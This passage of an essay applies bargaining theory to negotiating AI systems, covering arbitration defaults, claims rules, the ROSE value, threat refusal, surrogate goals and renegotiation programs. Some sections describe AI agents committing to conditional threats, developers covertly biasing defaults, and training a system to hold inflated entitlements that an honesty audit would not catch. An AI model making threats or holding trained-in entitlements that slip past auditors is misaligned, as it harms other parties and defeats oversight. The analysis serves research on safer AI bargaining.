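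Magenau (1983), in *The Impact of Alternative Impasse Procedures on Bargaining*, also found that negotiators reached more voluntary agreements when they faced the prospect of a strike rather than arbitration. Final-offer arbitration brought the sides closer together than conventional arbitration did, but only under certain conditions, one of which was that they had already reached an impasse.

Many other experiments have found fewer disputes under conventional arbitration than under final-offer arbitration. Dickinson, in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, tested a hybrid of the two that should in theory have brought the two sides' offers together, but it had the highest dispute rate of the three.

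Overconfidence may explain part of this. In one early experiment, bargainers put the chance that the arbitrator would choose their offer at 68% on average, although the two sides' chances must add up to 100%. In a later article, Dickinson shows that optimism about the arbitrator's views pushes final offers further apart and leads to more disputes. If the arbitrator were an AI model that both sides could consult beforehand, such optimism should matter less. Each side might then focus on finding arguments that sway the model.

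A default that leads to fewer disputes can still waste more. If 10% of negotiations end in dispute and both sides then get nothing, 10% of the value is wasted on average. If a third end in dispute, less than that is wasted as long as each arbitration uses up less than 30% of what is at stake. For A and B, at those rates, a default that wastes 30 units per dispute would waste almost exactly as much on average as one that wastes 100.

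Another worry is that parties who use arbitration once will come to rely on it. *Is Arbitration Addictive?* found no sign of this in a laboratory experiment and only weak evidence in data on teachers in British Columbia.

### Who writes the default

If one developer makes both agents, it can choose a default. If A and B have different developers, the developers have to negotiate one. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that the designers will agree on the rules. They prefer rules that treat all agents alike, because assigning different roles would require another negotiation, which would need its own rules.

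A default that treats the agents alike may not persuade both developers to sign up. A holds 50 units today, and a default of 0 and 0 would lead to a deal that gives it 50, so its developer would gain nothing. That developer might accept fallbacks of 20 and 10, which lead to a 55–45 split. If the developers can't agree, their agents will negotiate without a designed default, and the fallback will be whatever each agent can hold or win.

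It would help to choose the default before either developer knows which agent will have the stronger position. But a leading developer can probably guess, and will prefer a rule that gives more to larger systems.

A developer that helps write the default can bias it without an obviously unfair rule, for example by choosing between measures that both sound neutral. Suppose a road has twice as many self-driving vehicles as human-driven ones. Dividing the road by number of vehicles gives human drivers 33% of it. But human drivers need longer gaps between vehicles. If each takes up one and a half times as much room as a self-driving vehicle, dividing the road by space needed gives human drivers 43%.

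A developer can also agree to a harsh default and then prepare for it. Suppose failed talks would shut down both systems, A and B, for a month and leave each with 10 units. If A's developer secretly rents backup capacity that would leave A with 30, A's share rises from 50 to 60, provided B learns of the backup before they settle. The developer could also propose an arbitrator trained on its own system's outputs, or insist on negotiating each issue separately when a package deal would help the other side.

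Such biases could go unnoticed for years, because nobody sees the default in operation unless talks fail. Yet a rule that favours A by 10 units gives A 5 extra units in every agreement. An independent body could trigger the default at random in 1% of negotiations and publish what each side received. If the default gave each side 0, this would waste an average of one unit per negotiation.

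## Claims and other reference points besides the fallback

A and B may accept the same fallback and still disagree about how to divide the gains. Either may base its claim on a promise in an earlier contract, a debt it thinks the other owes, or just what it hoped to get. Suppose they signed a contract giving A 80 units and B 60, when they expected pooling to create 140. If pooling creates only 100, they can't honour the contract in full.

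Economists call the 80 and the 60 "claims". B will refuse an agreement that gives it less than its real fallback, but it may well accept one that gives it less than its claim. For this reason, the game theorist Dominik Karos warns against confusing claims with fallbacks. A claim is also less binding than a demand in DiGiovanni's model, where agents that had committed to demanding 80 and 60 would fail to agree.

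### The proportional solution

Youngsub Chun and William Thomson added claims to Nash's bargaining problem in 1992. Their version has a set of possible agreements, a fallback inside the set and a claims point outside it. They had in mind cases such as a company that promised its workers and managers more than it can now afford.

Albizuri, Dietzenbacher and Zarzuelo (2019), in *Bargaining with Independence of Higher or Irrelevant Claims*, describe the main solution to such problems. It starts at the fallback and moves in a straight line towards the claims point until it runs out of possible agreements. Both sides therefore get the same fraction of the distance from their fallback to their claim. If cA and cB are the claims, that fraction is

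(100 − dA − dB) / (cA + cB − dA − dB).

With conflict as the fallback, A can expect 25 units and B 45, so A is 55 short of its claim and B is 15 short. The surplus of 30 covers three sevenths of the total shortfall of 70, so A gets 25 + 23.6 = 48.6 and B gets 45 + 6.4 = 51.4. The table shows the same calculation for the other candidates.

| Fallback | Payoffs for A and B | Split without claims | Split with claims |
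|---|---|---|---|
| Open conflict | 25, 45 | 40–60 | 48.6–51.4 |
| Current holdings | 50, 20 | 65–35 | 62.9–37.1 |
| No contact | 40, 30 | 55–45 | 57.1–42.9 |
| A default of nothing | 0, 0 | 50–50 | 57.1–42.9 |

Without claims, A gets 25 more units when the fallback is current holdings than when it is conflict. With claims, the difference is 14.3, so the choice of fallback still matters, but less. It would not matter if the claims added up to exactly 100, because both sides would then get what they claimed. With very large claims, the difference grows back towards 25.

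However, claims don't change what B can get by fighting. If the sides bargain from current holdings, the claims raise B's share from 35 to 37.1, still well below the 45 it can expect from a war.

The proportional solution is the only one that meets four conditions. Three are close to Nash's conditions on efficiency, symmetry and units of payoff, except that the symmetry condition applies only when the two sides' claims are also equal. The fourth is that neither side becomes worse off when more agreements become possible. In problems without claims, no rule can meet all four. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, for example, one side can end up worse off when new agreements raise the other side's maximum payoff.

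When the sides can't transfer value freely, the proportional solution can select an agreement where one side could still gain without hurting the other. *Efficient solutions for bargaining problems with claims* (1994) proposes extensions that capture these gains. Lombardi and Yoshihara extend the proportional solution to cases where the set of possible agreements isn't convex, as can happen when the parties can't use lotteries.

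### Dividing an estate that is too small

Courts face a similar problem when a person or firm leaves debts larger than its assets. Barry O'Neill gave this problem its standard mathematical form in 1982, and economists have since compared many rules for it. Four of the main ones are:

- Proportional division pays every creditor the same fraction of its claim.
- Equal awards pays every creditor the same amount, except that nobody gets more than it claimed.
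- Equal losses leaves every creditor short by the same amount, except that nobody gets less than zero.
- Division of the contested amount gives each of two creditors whatever the other doesn't claim, and splits the rest equally.

The contested-amount rule comes from the Talmud. If one person claims a whole garment and another claims half, the second has conceded half to the first. They split the other half equally, so the first gets three quarters.

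Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game theoretic analysis of a bankruptcy problem from the Talmud*, used this principle to explain another passage, about three creditors owed 100, 200 and 300. Commentators had puzzled over the passage for about 1,500 years, according to *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors*. The creditors get 50, 100 and 150 from an estate of 300, which looks like proportional division, but they get 50, 75 and 75 from an estate of 200.

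In the second case, the first two creditors have 125 between them. The first claims only 100, so it concedes 25 to the second, which claims all 125. Splitting the contested 100 equally then gives them 50 and 75, as the Talmud says. The same check works for every other pair and for the estate of 300.

Creditors can't usually fight a court for the estate, but A and B might fight each other, so it makes sense to give each its fallback first and apply the rules only to the surplus of 30. Each side's remaining claim is then its original claim minus its fallback. This is 55 for A and 15 for B with the conflict fallback, and 30 for A and 40 for B with current holdings.

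| Rule | Conflict fallback | Current holdings | Current holdings if A claims 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal losses | 55–45 | 60–40 | 80–20 |
| Proportional | 48.6–51.4 | 62.9–37.1 | 78.8–21.2 |
| Contested amount | 47.5–52.5 | 65–35 | 65–35 |
| Equal awards | 40–60 | 65–35 | 65–35 |

Equal losses narrows the gap between the two fallbacks the most, from 25 units to 5, but it also rewards A the most for inventing a larger claim. Under equal awards, A gains nothing by exaggerating, but the gap stays at 25. The more influence a rule gives claims over the result, the more reason each side has to inflate them, which is the main difficulty with using claims at all.

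Albizuri and colleagues study a property they call independence of higher claims, which blocks much of this exaggeration. If two parties are otherwise in the same position, the one with the smaller claim gets the same amount however much the other raises its claim. Equal awards is the only efficient and symmetric bankruptcy rule with this property. For bargaining in general, Albizuri and colleagues derive a version of the Nash solution that maximises the product of gains while giving neither side more than its claim. With transferable utility, this solution differs from the ordinary split only when one side claims less than that split would have given it.

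The contested-amount rule is a compromise. A claim to more than the whole surplus counts as a claim to all of it, so A gains nothing by claiming 1,000. But B can still gain from smaller exaggerations. With the conflict fallback, B's original claim of 60 covers only half the surplus, and raising it to 75 increases B's share from 52.5 to 60.

### Earlier agreements and best hopes

A reference point can also be an outcome that both sides could still have. In *Resolving a Conflict Situation with a Reference Outcome*, Gupta and Livne (1988) consider bargainers who already have a modest deal to improve on. That deal must be better for both sides than no agreement and leave room for improvement, and both sides must agree that the final deal should be better still for each of them.

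Their solution is a variation on the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. It moves in a straight line from the earlier deal towards the point where each side gets the most it could hope for. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units. A smaller partnership last year gave them 45 each, and failure would leave A with 40 and B with 30. A could hope for at most 70, since B needs at least 30, and B could hope for at most 60. Last year's deal is 25 units short of A's maximum and 15 short of B's, so they divide the remaining 10 units in that ratio. A gets 51.25 and B gets 48.75, compared with 55 and 45 if they ignore last year's deal.

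Last year's deal is easy to verify if both sides signed it, and neither can change it now. But a system that expects future negotiators to use its first deal as a reference point has a reason to bargain much harder over that deal, even if the amounts are small. The two sides may also disagree about which of several earlier deals to use.

If neither side has a contract, each might claim the most it could get while leaving the other its fallback. The proportional solution then becomes the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, so A and B still split the surplus equally.

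Claims can also supply the starting point. Gerber (1997), in *An Extension of the Raiffa-Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems with Claims*, uses them to define a status quo and then solves the problem as an ordinary bargaining problem. One simple way is to start each side with what would remain if the other got its full claim. A then starts with 40 and B with 20, and splitting the remaining 40 equally gives A 60 and B 40. But with conflict as the real fallback, B would reject 40.

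### Doing without a given fallback

Sometimes nobody knows what will happen if the parties fail to agree. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, imagines two roommates in the only available flat in town, trying to agree on rules for cleaning and inviting friends. If they fail, they still have to live together, and some pattern of behaviour will emerge, but they don't know which one. Two AI systems that share a data centre could be in the same position.

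Vartiainen proposes choosing the agreement and the reference point together. From all possible outcomes, the rule selects a worse one as the reference point and a better one as the agreement, so as to maximize the product of the two sides' gains in going from the worse to the better. This is Nash's rule, except that the fallback is chosen instead of given, and it follows from versions of Nash's conditions.

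If A and B can divide up to 100 units in any way that leaves each with at least 20, the reference point is 20 for each, and the split is 50–50. Neither side's holdings or history enter the calculation, so neither can gain by seizing anything before the talks. But if B finds a way to leave A with nothing, the possible outcomes now include 0 for A and 20 for B. That outcome becomes the reference point, and the split moves to 40–60. B gains 10 units by finding a new way to hurt A, as it could when the two sides chose their fallbacks as threats.

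The designers could leave such outcomes off the list, but they would then be deciding which harms count, much as they do when they write a default.

*Bargaining with endogenous disagreement* (Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters, 2011) develops a similar extension of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The extended rule draws a line from the point where both sides get their worst possible payoffs to the point where both get their best. The highest possible outcome on the line is the compromise, and the lowest is the disagreement outcome. In the example with A and B, this rule gives the same answers as Vartiainen's, including the reward for B's new weapon.

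Bozbay and colleagues' working paper interprets the lower outcome as what happens if the sides don't accept the compromise. The published version allows other readings. The difference matters in practice because the lower outcome is a real fallback only if someone would carry it out. Vartiainen notes that work on arbitration typically doesn't explain why anyone would.

*Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (Soileau, 2008) replaces the fallback with a fair coin flip that decides which side picks the agreement if talks fail. The winner can take whatever it likes, as long as it doesn't withhold something that would help the other side at no loss to itself.

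With transferable utility, this leads to 50–50, like the coin-toss default described earlier. The method is more interesting when value doesn't transfer one for one. Suppose that when A gets x, the most B can get is 100 − x²/100:

1. A would pick 100 for itself and 0 for B, and B would pick the reverse. Each can expect 50 from the coin toss, so neither will accept less.
2. Among the agreements that remain, A's favourite gives it 70.7 and leaves B with 50. B's favourite gives B 75 and leaves A with 50. The average is about 60 for A and 62.5 for B, which becomes the new minimum.
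3. Repeating this closes in on about 61 for A and 63 for B.

The calculation needs only the set of possible agreements, but the coin toss is still a fallback that someone has to enforce.

### How people treat claims that can't all be met

Gächter and Riedl (2003), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, tested whether claims matter once they have lost all legal force. They paired 90 students in Vienna, and each pair played the heads of two departments in an imaginary firm. The firm had 2,490 points for their salaries. Whichever of the two did better in a general knowledge quiz earned a claim to 1,660 points, and the other had a claim to 830.

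Each pair then rolled two dice. If the total was 11 or 12, a one-in-twelve chance, they received their claims. Otherwise the firm cut the budget to 2,050 points, and the pair had 15 minutes to agree on how to share it. If they failed, each got only a fee for turning up.

Both players had the same fallback, so the Nash solution is an equal split if they care only about money. Earlier experiments with the same symmetric fallback and no claims had produced equal splits almost every time. In this experiment, only 11% of agreements were equal splits. The quiz winner got 60.5% on average, and the most common result was the proportional split, about 67%.

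Gächter and Riedl privately asked participants, before they bargained, what split a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. Winners thought they should get 64%, and losers thought the winner should get 61.6%. The losers' answer is more surprising, because they thought it fair to get less than 40% even though they had equal bargaining power.

People still bargained for an advantage. In opening offers, winners asked for 71.6% on average, and losers offered them 52.4%. In 23 of the 45 pairs, the shares the two people thought they deserved added up to more than the budget. Claims gave the pairs something to agree on, but pairs whose claims conflicted in this way took 737 seconds on average to agree, compared with 435 for the others. Many agreements came in the last minute.

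Gächter and Riedl also mention a real case that looks less proportional. When United Airlines faced bankruptcy in 2002 and 2003, its highly paid pilots took temporary pay cuts of 29% and its flight attendants took 9%. A proportional rule would have cut both by the same percentage. But the two groups may have differed in bargaining power as well as in their claims, so we can't tell from this case which rule people prefer.

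In the experiment, the quiz determined each participant's claim, and nobody could invent a larger one. The results are good evidence that people respect claims they regard as earned, but much weaker evidence about what happens when each side sets its own claim.

### Small claims and large ones in territorial disputes

States choose their own claims and often keep them small. Schultz and Goemans (2019), in *Aims, claims, and the bargaining model of war*, point out that two neighbours usually argue over a well-defined piece of territory, though in principle they could bargain over all the territory they hold between them. A state may have little use for more land, or may find it too expensive to absorb and govern.

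Traditional models of war imply that small demands are a bad tactic, because a state that asks for little seems to have little reason to fight. Schultz and Goemans show that this changes when some states have limited aims. If a rival may want only one valley, its demand for that valley can be credible, and a deal that grants it can survive a later change in the balance of power.

In territorial disputes from 1947 to 2000, the geographic size of a claim was only weakly related to the two sides' relative power, and dramatic changes in power did not affect it. Challengers with smaller claims were more likely to get some concession. This may be partly because a small request is easier to grant, and a state that gets some concession on a large claim could still end up with more land.

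A claim that stays fixed while power changes, such as a claim to a particular data centre, would be useful to A and B. Their odds of winning a war might change with every new model or shipment of chips, and a split based on those odds would change with them.

But there is also a case for asking for more. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, analyses a model similar to Fearon's and finds that larger demands can make a state look more willing to fight for a better outcome, even when the state loses nothing by making the demand. This happens when both sides share the benefits of avoiding a conflict, but not when one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A and B split the surplus equally in most of the examples here, so Trager's result suggests that they would have a reason to exaggerate even if no formula used their claims.

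### Keeping claims honest

With conflict as the fallback, B can raise its share under the proportional solution from 51.4 to 60 by claiming 100 instead of 60. A then has a strong incentive to inflate its own claim. If both claim 1,000, the split is 40.2 for A and 59.8 for B, almost the same as without claims. Unlimited claims therefore lose their influence once both sides exaggerate, and a side that reports honestly does worse than one that exaggerates.

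The simplest remedy is to cap each side's claim at the most it could possibly get, as Chun and Thomson's original model did. Albizuri and colleagues remove this cap. If the cap were 100 and A and B both claimed that much, the gap between the conflict and current-holdings splits would be 19.2 units, about halfway between the gap with the original claims and the gap with no claims.

Evidence can limit claims more tightly. The 80 and 60 came from one contract that both sides signed when they expected 140 units, so the claims could not add up to more than 140. A digital signature would let either side prove what the contract said. Promises from anyone else should not count, since B could easily get a friendly system to sign a contract promising it 1,000 units from the pool.

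A signed contract may still be unfair. If B got its promise of 60 by threatening to disable A's hardware, basing B's claim on the contract would reward that threat in every later negotiation. A protocol could exclude contracts that a side signed under threat, but A would need records to prove the threat, and would have a reason to describe ordinary hard bargaining as one.

Debts also raise the question of whether to count them in the claims or in the fallback. Suppose B says that A took 10 units from it and owes them back. If the sides bargain from current holdings and add the 10 units to B's claim, B's share rises only from 37.1 to 38.8. If they instead correct the holdings to 40 for A and 30 for B, B gets 42.9. The sides should therefore correct the fallback for a proven seizure, but they shouldn't also add the 10 units to B's claim, because that would compensate B twice for the same loss.

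Penalties could deter false claims that are hard to check in advance. With current holdings as the fallback, A gains 3.8 units by claiming 100 instead of 80. If an auditor examines one claim in five and catches every false claim it examines, correcting A's claim and fining A more than about 15 units when caught would make the exaggeration unprofitable on average.

None of this works on a claim based on a feeling of entitlement. A developer could train its system to sincerely believe that it deserves 90 units, and an auditor who checked the system for lying would find nothing wrong. In Vienna, people with incompatible views of fairness took longer to agree but usually did, while two systems trained to hold such views firmly might fail to reach agreement.

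## Limiting what threats gain and what breakdown costs

Two systems that can't agree on a fallback, or on what they owe each other, can still make threats less rewarding and failed talks less harmful. They can adopt a division rule that ignores each side's power to destroy, or refuse to give in to threats. They can also bargain as usual but change what happens if the talks fail.

### The ROSE value

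Diffractor, who criticised the coco value for rewarding nastier threats, later proposed a replacement called the ROSE value (random-order surplus extraction). Its main requirement is threat resistance, which means the division must stay the same if every player gains the ability to destroy others' payoffs without reducing their own. Players can use this ability alongside any other action.

The simplest case is one in which only B acts and A can only pay. Here B decides how to use a computing cluster:

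| B's action | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Run its own jobs | 10 | 40 |
| Share the cluster | 50 | 30 |
| Delete A's data | −40 | 35 |

Sharing creates the largest total, 80, but B prefers its own jobs. Under the ROSE value, A transfers 10 units to B, which makes sharing as good for B as its own jobs, and both end up with 40. The option to delete data doesn't change this outcome, but it would raise what B gets under the coco value from 55 to 77.5.

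Diffractor's earlier proposal, an equilibrium fallback, also leaves the deletion out here and gives B 55. But if deleting the data were worth 40.1 to B, it would become B's best action after a breakdown, and B's share would rise to about 80. Under the ROSE value, the same change would raise B's share by only 0.1.

Diffractor proves that in this simple case no other rule is threat-resistant and also meets four ordinary conditions. Nobody gets less than they could guarantee alone, no value goes to waste, duplicate actions change nothing, and B never loses by having more actions. For the cluster, the proof goes like this:

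1. Suppose B could only share or press a button that gives each side 40. B can guarantee itself 40 and A can't get less than 40, so each must get 40.
2. Give B the power to destroy payoffs. By threat resistance, nothing changes.
3. Running its own jobs is now the same as pressing the button and destroying 30 of A's units. Deleting the data is the same as pressing it and destroying 80 of A's units and 5 of B's. Adding both to the list of actions changes nothing.
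4. Take away the button and the power to destroy. B has fewer actions, so it can't get more than 40, but it can still guarantee 40 by running its own jobs. A gets the other 40.

When both sides can act, a coin toss decides which goes first. The first side commits to an action, expecting the second to respond in its own best interest. The first side then pays the second just enough to choose the response with the largest total payoff. Finally, the second side proposes the best arrangement overall, gives the first side what it could have secured, and keeps the rest. The ROSE value is the average over the two results of the toss.

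For the two hot-dog vendors, the largest total was $680, with vendor 1 at the beach and vendor 2 at the airport. If vendor 1 has the initiative, it commits to the beach, where vendor 2's best reply earns vendor 2 $100, so vendor 1 can secure the remaining $580. If vendor 2 has the initiative, it also commits to the beach. The most they can then earn together is $440, and vendor 1's best reply earns vendor 1 $300, so vendor 2 can secure $140, which leaves vendor 1 with $540 of the $680. The ROSE values are the averages, $560 for vendor 1 and $120 for vendor 2, compared with coco values of $440 and $240. If vendor 2 could destroy $200 of vendor 1's takings, the coco values would become $340 each and the ROSE values would not change.

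A reader objected that this rule would ruin an honest baker. Suppose Bob has baked a loaf, which he can give to Alice or throw away. Under the ROSE value, Alice pays him one cent. The reader suggested that they could agree on a price before Bob bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, Alice would pay $1.01, and if she had only an even chance of wanting bread, she could promise to pay $2.02 if she did. Even then, Bob makes about a cent however much she loves bread. Vendor 2 is in a similar position, because its move to the airport creates $280 and it gets only $20 more than it would from ordinary competition. The rule treats withholding a benefit much like threatening harm, so a system that expects others to use the rule has little reason to make things that only others value.

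### Threats the ROSE value still rewards

Diffractor's destructive buttons do the same damage whatever the target does, whereas a conditional threat spoils only the responses that the threatener dislikes. Suppose vendor 2 can burn vendor 1's takings at the beach but not at the airport. When vendor 2 has the initiative and takes the beach, vendor 1's best reply is now worth $240, so vendor 2 can secure $200. The ROSE values become $530 and $150. Burning $60 is enough to produce these values, and burning more gains vendor 2 nothing, so the reward is limited. But AI systems may be especially good at committing to conditional threats, such as attacking only if the other side refuses.

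Diffractor also admits that when the players can't pay each other, a bargaining problem can have several ROSE solutions, and the players must then bargain over which one to use. Diffractor tentatively suggests repeating the process, since each round should leave less to bargain over.

The problem is even harder for larger groups. The obvious extension is to add players to a coalition in random order and give each a share based on what it contributes. Diffractor tests this on an example where one player is a bomb that will destroy a shared house unless somebody gives it a dollar. The bomb makes almost every coalition it joins worse off, so its share is negative, nobody pays it, and it explodes. A modified version gives every player at least what it could guarantee alone, but Diffractor could not prove that this version always has a solution when players can't pay each other.

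### Refusing to pay

A side that is known to refuse threats gives others little reason to make them. Suppose B threatens to disable A's hardware unless A hands over 10 units. As before, an attack would make A lose 30 units and B lose 5. If A pays with probability p, B can expect

10p − 5(1 − p)

from making the threat. This is positive only if p is above one third, so A can remove B's motive by refusing more than two thirds of the time.

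This policy deters B only if B knows about it in advance. If B still makes the threat and carries it out when A refuses, A loses 30 units instead of 10. Some agents may carry out threats even without having committed to do so. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda notes that people often reject unfair offers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and that AI systems could pick up similar habits in training.

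A policy of refusing threats also needs a definition of a threat, and the two sides may not share one. Diffractor imagines a driver in the game of Chicken who always goes straight. The opponent proposes choosing at random who swerves, and promises to crash if the driver refuses. The driver dismisses this as a threat because the opponent would crash only to change the driver's behaviour. If both drivers reason this way, neither will swerve and they will crash.

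A and B could do the same over the 10 units that A took. B announces that it will attack unless A returns them, which A regards as extortion. A announces that it will reject any deal that treats the units as B's, which B regards as an attempt to profit from theft. Both refuse on principle, and they fight. Refusing threats therefore doesn't avoid the dispute over the fallback.

Bad timing can also lead to incompatible demands. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could promise to lower its demand if the two conflicted, but the risk that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more might deter it.

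Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, has suggested sometimes refusing an unfair demand instead of always refusing it. Suppose A thinks a fair split gives A 55 and B 45, but B demands 60, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If A accepts with a probability just below 75%, B can expect slightly less than the 45 it would have got by asking for that amount. B gains nothing from the larger demand, but most such disputes still end in a deal.

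### Surrogate goals

Refusal does not reduce the harm when deterrence fails. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the agent's owner values. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Baumann first published it in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017).

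Suppose A's developer makes A care about B deleting 4 units of B's own resources as much as it cares about an attack on its hardware. The table shows the real gains and losses, with those of A's developer first.

| | No threat | B threatens A's hardware | B threatens to delete 4 of its own units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | 0, 0 | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| A refuses | 0, 0 | −30, −5 | 0, −4 |

B should choose the second threat, because it gains the same from either threat if A pays and loses less from the second if A refuses. If A pays 40% of the time, choosing the second threat reduces the developer's expected loss from 22 units to 4 and raises B's expected gain from 1 to 1.6.

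The discount that makes B prefer the surrogate threat can also lead B to make threats it otherwise wouldn't. B now gains from a threat if A pays more than 29% of the time, compared with 33% before. If A pays 30% of the time, B would have left A alone without the surrogate goal but now threatens it, which leaves the developer 3 units worse off on average. A smaller discount reduces this risk, but the sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. If attacking the hardware would in fact make B lose only 3 units, B would still threaten the hardware.

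The arrangement also works only if A responds to both threats in the same way. If A knows the second threat is harmless, it may be more inclined to refuse it, and B would then go back to threatening the hardware. But an agent that really cares about its surrogate goal might want to protect that goal with a second one. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda, each new goal would have to be slightly more attractive to threaten than the last, so the agent could end up giving away much more.

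### Improving a game without predicting it

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers people who have representatives play a game for them and can jointly change the representatives' instructions. The change has to benefit everyone, even if nobody can predict how the representatives would have played without it.

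Choosing between games often requires predicting how the players would play them. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), Alice and Bob can either play Chicken or each take a guaranteed $5, and the better choice depends on how they would play Chicken. The theory avoids the need for such predictions by comparing games with the same structure. Under an assumption set out in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), players will play two such games alike once any action that is always worse than another has been removed.

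*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies this to a game of Chicken in which player 2 can also concede. Conceding gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing, so player 2 would never choose it. Before playing, the players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and to let what they write determine their actions and payments.

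| Answers of players 1 and 2 | Ordinary payoffs | New payoffs | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots between crashing and both swerving |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 4 |

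Every payoff in the new game is half the old one plus 2.5. This leaves each player's preferences between gambles unchanged, so both have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Neither is worse off than in the old game, whatever they would have done there.

If player 2 couldn't concede, every outcome except a crash would total 6, leaving nothing extra to share. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling an outsider a contract that pays 24 whenever both players write "dare". If both do, they avoid the crash but still lose as much as if they had crashed, and the outsider gets the 24 that a crash would have destroyed. An outsider who thinks each player will dare one time in six would pay up to two thirds of a unit for the contract, which the players keep whatever happens. The outsider must have no influence over the players' choices, and the players mustn't learn the price before they play,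 because they could infer from it how others expect them to act.

In tests on random games, payments made these improvements much more common and larger. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, since the players could argue over how to share the gains.

### Renegotiation programs

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask when agents would individually choose such an arrangement. In one example, two AI assistants try to schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's owner and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get nothing. Each assistant may insist on its owner's favourite because it expects the other to yield.

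A renegotiation program adds a second chance:

1. It reads the other program. If that program can't renegotiate, it follows its own default strategy.
2. If the other program can renegotiate, it works out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, it compares its own proposed replacement with the other program's.
4. If the proposals match, it plays its part in the replacement. Otherwise it follows its default.

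If both assistants insist on their favourites and both propose slot 3 as the replacement, each owner gets 1 instead of nothing. But their proposals might not match. In a more flexible version, each program offers a set of acceptable replacements, and a shared rule picks one from the overlap. The set can depend on the other program, so an assistant can make a modest offer to a stubborn opponent without getting less from a generous one.

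DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that agents have no reason to reject programs that guarantee each of them at least its payoff from its least favourite efficient outcome. If all of them use such programs, nobody does worse than by fully conceding. For the meeting, that means at least 1 each. The proof assumes that:

- the agents submit their programs simultaneously and can read each other's programs exactly;
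- they know each other's possible actions and payoffs;
- none of them expects others to punish it for being willing to renegotiate, or for adding the replacements that provide the guarantee;
- adding replacements that everyone likes at least as much as the current one never makes the shared rule's choice worse for anyone;
- an agent that is indifferent between two programs chooses the one that accepts more replacements.

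The guarantee matters most when conflict is worse than surrender. If A conceded all 100 units to B, A would get nothing, but an ordinary war is worth 25 to A and 45 to B, so the guarantee doesn't help either of them avoid it. If war would leave each with a loss of 50, the guarantee would help, because each could be sure of getting at least 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that, under their assumptions, no higher guarantee is possible in general.

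An agent can offer this much because the replacement gives its opponent no more than the opponent would have got by conceding, unless the original outcome already gave the opponent more. But in its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk now questions the assumption about punishment. If A always offers the minimum, B has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. A could make the offer only to opponents that don't exploit it, but the Center has not yet confirmed that this fixes the proof.

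### Better than the default, but is it the best choice?

Oesterheld has pointed out a gap in the argument for these methods. Even if an arrangement is better than an agent's default strategy, the agent shouldn't necessarily choose it, because a third strategy might be better than both. In the earlier example, A's developer expects to lose 22 units by default and 4 with a surrogate goal. But if B knew that A would refuse every threat, B would make none, and the developer would lose nothing. So the developer still needs a reason to prefer the surrogate goal to refusing every threat.

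One possible reason is that refusal may lead to a collision, whereas adopting a surrogate goal isn't an attempt to take anything from B. It also doesn't require the developer to judge who has the stronger bargaining position. The Center's agenda describes a more general way to close the gap, which is to look for changes that improve every strategy an agent might use, as renegotiation programs are meant to do. The agent can then pick its strategy as before and add the improvement.

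Making breakdown less harmful could still lead to higher demands. If A has a surrogate goal, its developer knows that refusing a surrogate threat does no real harm, and might train A to drive a harder bargain. B would then have good reason not to cooperate with the arrangement. One remedy is to give A the surrogate goal before it chooses its demands, so that it cares about the threats those demands might provoke.

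Developers could accidentally prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. In another of the Center's examples, developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems wiped out humanity, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, because nobody would be left to approve the change.

### Giving language models a surrogate goal

In April 2026, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues reported the first experiments with surrogate goals in language models (*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*). They drafted 101 scenarios with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. A third version of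 each scenario contains a pointless threat.

The models had to decide whether to give in, 20 times per scenario. The aim was for a model with the surrogate goal to give in to money-burning threats as often as the unmodified model gave in to ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained GPT-3.5 to answer money-burning threats with the kind of responses models gave to ordinary threats.
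- A three-step procedure used separate prompts to detect a money-burning threat, rewrite it as an ordinary one, and decide how to respond. The final prompt contained only the rewritten threat, so the model could not know that the original was harmless.
- The fourth method was the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, with the three-step procedure close behind. The simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own responses also worked better than fine-tuning it on responses from the more capable GPT-4.

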